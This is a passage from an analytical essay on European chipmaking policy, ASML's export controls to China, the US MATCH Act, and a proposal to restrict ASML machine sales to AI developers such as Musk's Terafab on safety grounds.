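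Europe has already tried this approach with chip factories. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030, but the EU's auditors concluded in 2025 that it would very probably miss the target. The act was supposed to stimulate €43 billion of public investment, of which the Commission controls only €4.5 billion. By Bruegel's count, the Commission had approved €13.75 billion in state aid by the end of 2025. The American government had awarded $33.7 billion in grants by January 2025. ASML estimated in 2022 that quadrupling Europe's output would require $264 billion of investment, far more than even the full €43 billion.

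Finding customers was a problem, as well as money. When Intel cancelled the act's planned flagship fab in Magdeburg, Germany, in July 2025, it gave too few committed customers as a main reason. European preference is meant to supply such customers. Fouquet supports buying European, but he has pointed out that there must first be something to buy. Companies won't build fabs without orders, and customers can't place orders until the fabs exist. Governments could break the deadlock by guaranteeing purchases, but they buy few chips themselves. Bruegel warns that forcing others to buy European would distort the market and might not work.

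Hijink agrees with the politicians about the problem. He said on the radio that Europe had little chip industry and the Netherlands no longer had a decent one. His reporting supports their remedy less. He thinks the trust and shared long-term goals among companies around Eindhoven are hard to copy, and the same is presumably true of the networks around TSMC's fabs. Bruegel similarly says that Taiwan and South Korea's advantage depends partly on the unwritten knowledge of a few experienced engineers.

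Bernardo Kastrup, who runs the Dutch chip company Euclyd, argues in *Europe's sovereign AI future doesn't need cutting-edge chip manufacturing* (2026) that Europe can do without leading-edge fabs. He says GPUs are wasteful because they were designed for video games, and that a chip designed for AI from the start could be more efficient by orders of magnitude. In his view, Europe could make such a chip in its existing fabs after modest upgrades, lose some of that efficiency, and still match the computing power that others get from GPUs. He would start with governments, armed forces and banks, which need fewer chips and care more about control than price.

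Kastrup sells what he recommends, and his article contains no measurements. Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs also differ greatly from graphics cards and have circuits dedicated to AI calculations, so the waste he hopes to remove may be smaller than he suggests. If his design works, a competitor could have TSMC make a similar one and benefit from better manufacturing too. That matters less to a defence ministry that wants a chip it can inspect and trust. Investors seem to find the idea plausible, since Euclyd raised more than €200 million in September 2026, according to Bits&Chips. Hijink's interviews are about the machines that make leading-edge chips and don't address whether older chips would be enough for AI.

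Bruegel considers leading-edge chip production in the EU unrealistic in the near future. It recommends "sovereignty through indispensability", which means controlling steps in the supply chain that no other country can avoid. A country that needs ASML's machines has a reason to keep supplying Europe with other things. American limits on sales of lithography machines to China, for example, work only if the Dutch cooperate.

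Some of Bruegel's evidence comes from Hijink. In October 2025 he and Jeroen Wester reported in NRC that the Chinese head of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, had used company money for his own chip factory in China. The Dutch government intervened, and China blocked exports of Nexperia chips that are made on wafers in Hamburg, then cut and packaged in Dongguan. European carmakers panicked, and the government suspended its intervention. Although Europe had the fab, China had the leverage because it controlled a later step in production.

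Hijink's reporting on ASML supports Bruegel's approach more than the other two. He said on the radio that ASML gives the Netherlands great influence in the world, and Beethoven is an example of a government spending money to keep such a strength. That influence can't replace the GPUs needed to train AI models, but it may help Europe secure them from abroad in a crisis, provided the Dutch government is willing to threaten to withhold machines and ASML can bear the loss of sales. Hijink also said the Netherlands holds this position only as long as China remains dependent on Western technology.

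## Can governments control advanced AI through chip machines?

A government that wants to influence who builds advanced AI has few physical things it can control. Algorithms are easy to copy, and a GPU fits in a suitcase. EUV machines are easier to control because each is the size of a bus and only ASML sells them. A government that controls ASML's sales can therefore decide which countries are able to make the best AI chips.

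### How the lever works

The basic tool is the export licence. ASML needs the Dutch government's permission to ship certain machines. Because ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, a Dutch refusal is enough to block a sale. If several companies sold them, a ban would work only if all their governments agreed to it. DUV machines are harder to control because Nikon and Canon sell them too, so Japan has to take part. Hijink pointed out to Lin that the controls affect all three companies.

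American law offers a second route, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. The Dutch government objects to such laws because it holds that each country is responsible for its own export rules.

Governments can also act after a machine is sold. Hijink told Lin that the machines need attention around the clock, and that ASML people call them babies that need nursing. Without this care, they malfunction or stop. A ban on parts and servicing would therefore reduce the output of fabs that already have the machines, and it would take effect much sooner than a ban on new machines.

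Stopping the machines remotely may be even faster. According to *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025), ASML employees told Dutch officials that the company could do this if China invaded Taiwan. A Taiwanese minister later confirmed that this "kill switch" exists. Using it would cut off the world's supply of advanced chips, so it is a plan for war and of no use for regulating AI in peacetime.

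### The limits on sales to China

Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that EUV machines have been off limits to China since 2019. Baazil and Koc count more than a hundred of them in Taiwan and none in China.

The limits on DUV came later and are looser. In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on the chip industry to keep China from developing its own AI capabilities, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023, according to Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025). In June 2023 the Dutch government decided that ASML needed licences to export its most advanced DUV machines to China. Washington was not satisfied and introduced its own measures that October to overrule the Dutch limits, Bits&Chips reported.

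The allies agree on EUV machines, so the argument is now about DUV machines. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML's exports of immersion machines to China were still only partly restricted in June 2026. Two months earlier, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' China committee, had warned the US secretary of state that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as the autumn, according to *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

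### "The Switzerland of semiconductors"

According to Hijink, these controls caught ASML unprepared because it had long ignored politics and had only a small government to defend it. In September 2026 he told NPO Radio 1 that politicians in The Hague did not understand the chip industry well, though this had improved lately because of constant American pressure. He said the Americans don't want complex equipment to go to China because China is an enormous technical competitor. This motive is more commercial than the one Clingendael describes, in which the American concern about AI is mainly national security.

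Hijink also told TaiwanPlus that ASML and TSMC both trade with two superpowers and are caught between them. "I think they both feel the responsibility to be the Switzerland of semiconductors," he said. By his account, both want to be neutral, which means not favouring one customer over another.

This is a good description of what the two companies want. ASML can treat Intel, Samsung and TSMC alike, and has good reason to, because each would object if a rival got machines first. But it has not been neutral between the United States and China since 2019, because it sells its best machines to only one side. Unlike Switzerland, which decides on its own neutrality, ASML needs a licence from a government that is itself under pressure.

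Baazil and Koc tell much the same story from the governments' side. They covered the conflict for Bloomberg News and spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, nearly all anonymously. ASML did not cooperate with their book. They write that the United States forces the Netherlands to restrict ASML's exports further and further, and they describe a broken gentlemen's agreement and anger in the White House. Hijink had the company's cooperation and could name many of the people he met, so readers can check more of his book. But Baazil and Koc's sources come from several sides of the negotiations and are probably better placed to describe them than ASML's managers.

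The two accounts differ mainly on how much ASML could have done. A reader of Hijink could conclude that ASML would have fared better if it had taken politics seriously earlier. In Baazil and Koc's version, two superpowers are fighting over a technology that both consider vital, and better lobbying by ASML would hardly have changed that. The second view fits the events of 2026 better, because ASML and the Dutch government knew by then what was at stake and still struggled to stop a bill in Congress.

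### The MATCH Act

The bill is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which members of both American parties support. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, described it to parliament in May in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* ("Questions from the MP Hoogeveen") (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). It would instruct the American government to persuade allies to restrict exports of important chipmaking equipment to entire countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials would refuse export applications by default. If the allies didn't comply within a set period, the United States could impose the restrictions on their exports itself.

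This would end ASML's immersion sales to China. The effect on servicing is less certain. Quell (2026) wrote in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the bill would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold there. Sjoerdsma described that spring's version more cautiously, as a licence requirement for certain customers, with applications again refused by default. He added that the final impact would depend on detailed rules and exceptions.

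The bill conflicts with how the Netherlands decides on licences. Under the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, officials judge each application on its merits and the rules don't single out any country. Sjoerdsma told parliament that export control is not an export ban. The difference is smaller than he suggests, because the Netherlands has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019. But the Dutch approach leaves room to approve a DUV machine for a factory that makes car chips, and the American bill would leave very little.

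ASML could also face two sets of laws it can't obey at once. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that China had issued a decree against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, and had announced a list of foreign organisations that help carry them out. If ASML followed the MATCH Act, it could be put on that list.

China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, and ASML expects around 20% in 2026, or about €9 billion at its current forecast. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML would probably not lose all of these sales for long, because its machines are scarce and it could offer many of them to other chipmakers. It couldn't replace the servicing income in the same way. The wider economic damage could be larger. Gore-Langton compared a halt in maintenance to China's 2025 block on Nexperia's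 chips, which left carmakers short within weeks.

The Dutch government first tried to prevent the MATCH Act by cooperating with the United States. On 23 June 2026 Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce dependence on China. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were already members, and the European Commission joined the same day. Sjoerdsma was in Washington mainly to argue against the bill, which had already passed a committee. According to Gore-Langton, the cabinet hoped that a reputation as a reliable partner would convince Congress that the existing limits were enough.

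It doesn't seem to have worked. By November the bill's supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the Dutch tone had hardened. The government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told MPs that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The lower house appealed to Congress that day not to pass the bill in this form (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, "Lower house calls on US Congress not to pass Match Act"). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet would also write to Congress, and called the bill "exceptionally unwise" and unnecessary given the existing rules (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, "Cabinet warns US about ASML restrictions").

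Congress had not yet voted. Dagblad010 expected a vote in mid-December and considered the bill almost certain to pass as long as it remained tied to the defence budget, but lawmakers often drop such additions while they negotiate the final text. Sjoerdsma said the bill was not certain to pass, but that the cabinet was preparing for it.

Peter Wennink, who led ASML until 2024, blames Europe for neglecting to protect the company. In a podcast in late November, he said that the United States had recognised ASML's strategic importance about ten years earlier, before the Netherlands and the rest of Europe did. He said Europe should have used far more of its political weight and told the Americans to keep their hands off ASML because it was European, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026) ("Former chief Wennink accuses Europe of negligence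 in protecting ASML").

He has a point about the timing, but he led ASML for most of those ten years and, as Hijink told NPO Radio 1, could phone the prime minister's office. When he explained why ASML is European, he listed German, Belgian, Swedish, French and English technology but left out the American light sources. If Europe threatened to withhold ASML's machines, the United States could threaten to withhold parts they need to work.

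### Do the controls slow China down?

Supporters say the controls keep China from making enough good AI chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the American controls a failure in Taiwan in May 2025, and said they had given Chinese companies the drive and the government support to develop faster. Nvidia would gain if the controls were lifted, because Huang wants to sell GPUs in China. He may still be right, but his argument is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking machines. A Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's GPUs will buy Huawei's, and Huawei can spend the money on developing better ones. But Huawei still needs a fab to make them, and controls on machines limit how many the fab can produce.

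China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes its advanced chips on DUV machines by printing several patterns on top of each other, a technique called multi-patterning. According to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026), this works for chips of the 7-nanometre generation but costs more, is hard to scale up and produces more faulty chips. Each wafer also spends longer in the machines, so a fab needs more machines for the same output.

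The 7-nanometre processors in Huawei's latest phones are comparable to those TSMC released in 2018, according to DW. Since at least 2025, some have claimed that SMIC has also made 5-nanometre circuits, but one successful circuit is little evidence of cost or volume. According to Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger*, SMIC seemed to have reached the limits of DUV, and the restrictions had clearly held China back. The evidence supports that assessment for the most advanced chips.

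A country that is behind in chips may not be as far behind in AI, though. A company with older chips can use more of them and pay for more electricity, or it can write better algorithms. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) concedes that Chinese chips are behind but argues that they can still speed up the country's AI. It cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese manufacturers were upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. CNAS sees this as a reason to restrict sales and servicing further. It is also the best argument for the MATCH Act's limits on DUV, because as long as China makes its AI chips with immersion machines, each machine it buys can add to its chip supply.

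But the bill would cover much more than AI. Joris Teer, an analyst at the EU security research agency EUISS, said Congress also hoped to curb China's growing share of the market for older chips, which are used in power grids, medical equipment and drones. A ban on all immersion machines would also hit the factories that make these chips.

Huang's argument rests on how China has responded to the controls. China's state-led "Big Fund" and related spending go back to 2014, five years before the EUV ban. MERICS's *Semiconductors* puts the fund's investment since then at more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion). China therefore wanted its own chip industry before the controls, but MERICS says they made that goal more urgent. Huawei took the central role in the effort after the United States sanctioned it in 2019.

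The results are clearest outside lithography. Michigan Public's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (2025) describes a crowd at a Shenzhen trade fair in the autumn of 2025 around the stand of SiCarrier, a government-backed company that makes equipment for depositing thin layers of material on wafers. American Affairs (2026) goes further, saying that an era of Chinese ascendancy in chipmaking equipment has arrived. This fits Hijink's observation after his trip to China that other fab equipment is easier to copy than ASML's machines.

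There have been several reports of attempts to do so:

- In December 2025, Reuters reported that former ASML engineers at a Chinese laboratory had helped build a prototype EUV machine, using parts and knowledge from older ones.
- In May 2026, Huawei said a new manufacturing method could give it cutting-edge chips within several years, according to NL Times' *Huawei to develop own chip tech, reducing dependence on ASML* (2026).
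- In June, the American government told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this, and nobody has published evidence for it.
- In July, Nieuws.nl's *Techmedium* (2026) passed on a report that China had started producing advanced chip machines of its own.

Gilli and colleagues explain why even a complete machine would not be enough. Engineers who took it apart could learn how components work and see some design choices. They would not gain the experience of making thousands of processes work together within tolerances often smaller than an atom, or have the suppliers and maintenance skills that keep a machine running. A prototype that produces EUV light is an achievement, but a fab needs a machine that prints hundreds of wafers an hour, day and night, with few errors.

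Both claims about the controls can be true, because the controls limit the chips China can make now and also give it a reason to end its dependence later. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how long China takes to copy EUV and how much those years matter for AI. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within a few years will accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for limiting China now.

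The case for extending the ban to all immersion machines is weaker. As long as Chinese fabs can buy from ASML, they have little reason to struggle with an inferior local machine. A ban would guarantee customers for Chinese machine makers, who would then gain practical experience they can't get by taking a machine apart. The Dutch parliament similarly warned in its letter to Congress that the United States could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch have an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but what Hijink saw happen with other equipment supports it.

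Taiwan's chip industry was supposed to protect the island, because the United States would defend a supplier it needed. Baazil and Koc argue that by cutting China off from TSMC's best chips and pushing it to make its own, the United States has also reduced what China would lose by invading. This is speculative, because chips are at most one of many things the Chinese government would weigh in deciding whether to invade.

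### Should ASML refuse customers for the sake of AI safety?

All of these controls are about which country gets the machines. In mid-2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in de Volkskrant to use such controls to ensure that ASML's most advanced machines go only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas.

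Musk announced Terafab in March, saying that Samsung, TSMC and his other suppliers were unwilling to expand as fast as his companies needed (van Gerven, 2026, *Musk takes chip manufacturing in-house*). The joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and Intel would make and package processors and memory. The full plan would cost $119 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject*. Terafab needs EUV machines, according to Quartz, and in June Musk made his case by video to ASML's staff at their annual technology conference.

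Some employees had objected on internal forums to Musk's appearance. Tamminga thought their objections were absurd, since Musk's orders could do more for ASML than all the Dutch government's support for the region. Hijink's part in this debate is small. Tamminga used his estimate that a fifth of the cost of a new fab goes to ASML, but that doesn't show whether Hijink thinks ASML should sell to Musk.

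Paul van Gerven, an editor at Bits&Chips, shares the concerns behind the proposal. He agrees that AI is advancing faster than governments can establish democratic oversight, and he doubts that all of them are willing to try. But he argues that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI.

A practical weakness of the proposal is that ASML sells to chipmakers, not AI developers. Terafab is unusual because the same businessman would own the factory and use the chips. If ASML refused him, he could keep buying chips from TSMC and Samsung, or Intel could order the machines, as it already does. To close these gaps, the Dutch government would have to make TSMC, Samsung and Intel promise not to supply certain AI companies, and then check that they kept the promise. A refusal would also take years to have an effect, since the machines already in use would keep producing chips.

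The politics would be harder still. The American government owns 9.9% of Intel and wants more chipmaking at home. The Netherlands has spent 2026 trying to talk Congress out of one bill, so it is in a poor position to block an American factory because its owner can't be trusted with AI. It would also have to defend the decision under EU rules written for military and security risks, using a standard of "safe" AI development that governments haven't agreed on.

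Still, van Gerven's alternative needs a means of enforcement. An international agreement on AI would have to specify what happens to a country or company that breaks it, and the supply of EUV machines is one of the few things the parties could realistically withhold. Maheshwari and Barten's idea would work better as part of such an agreement, if it included the United States, than as a Dutch policy.
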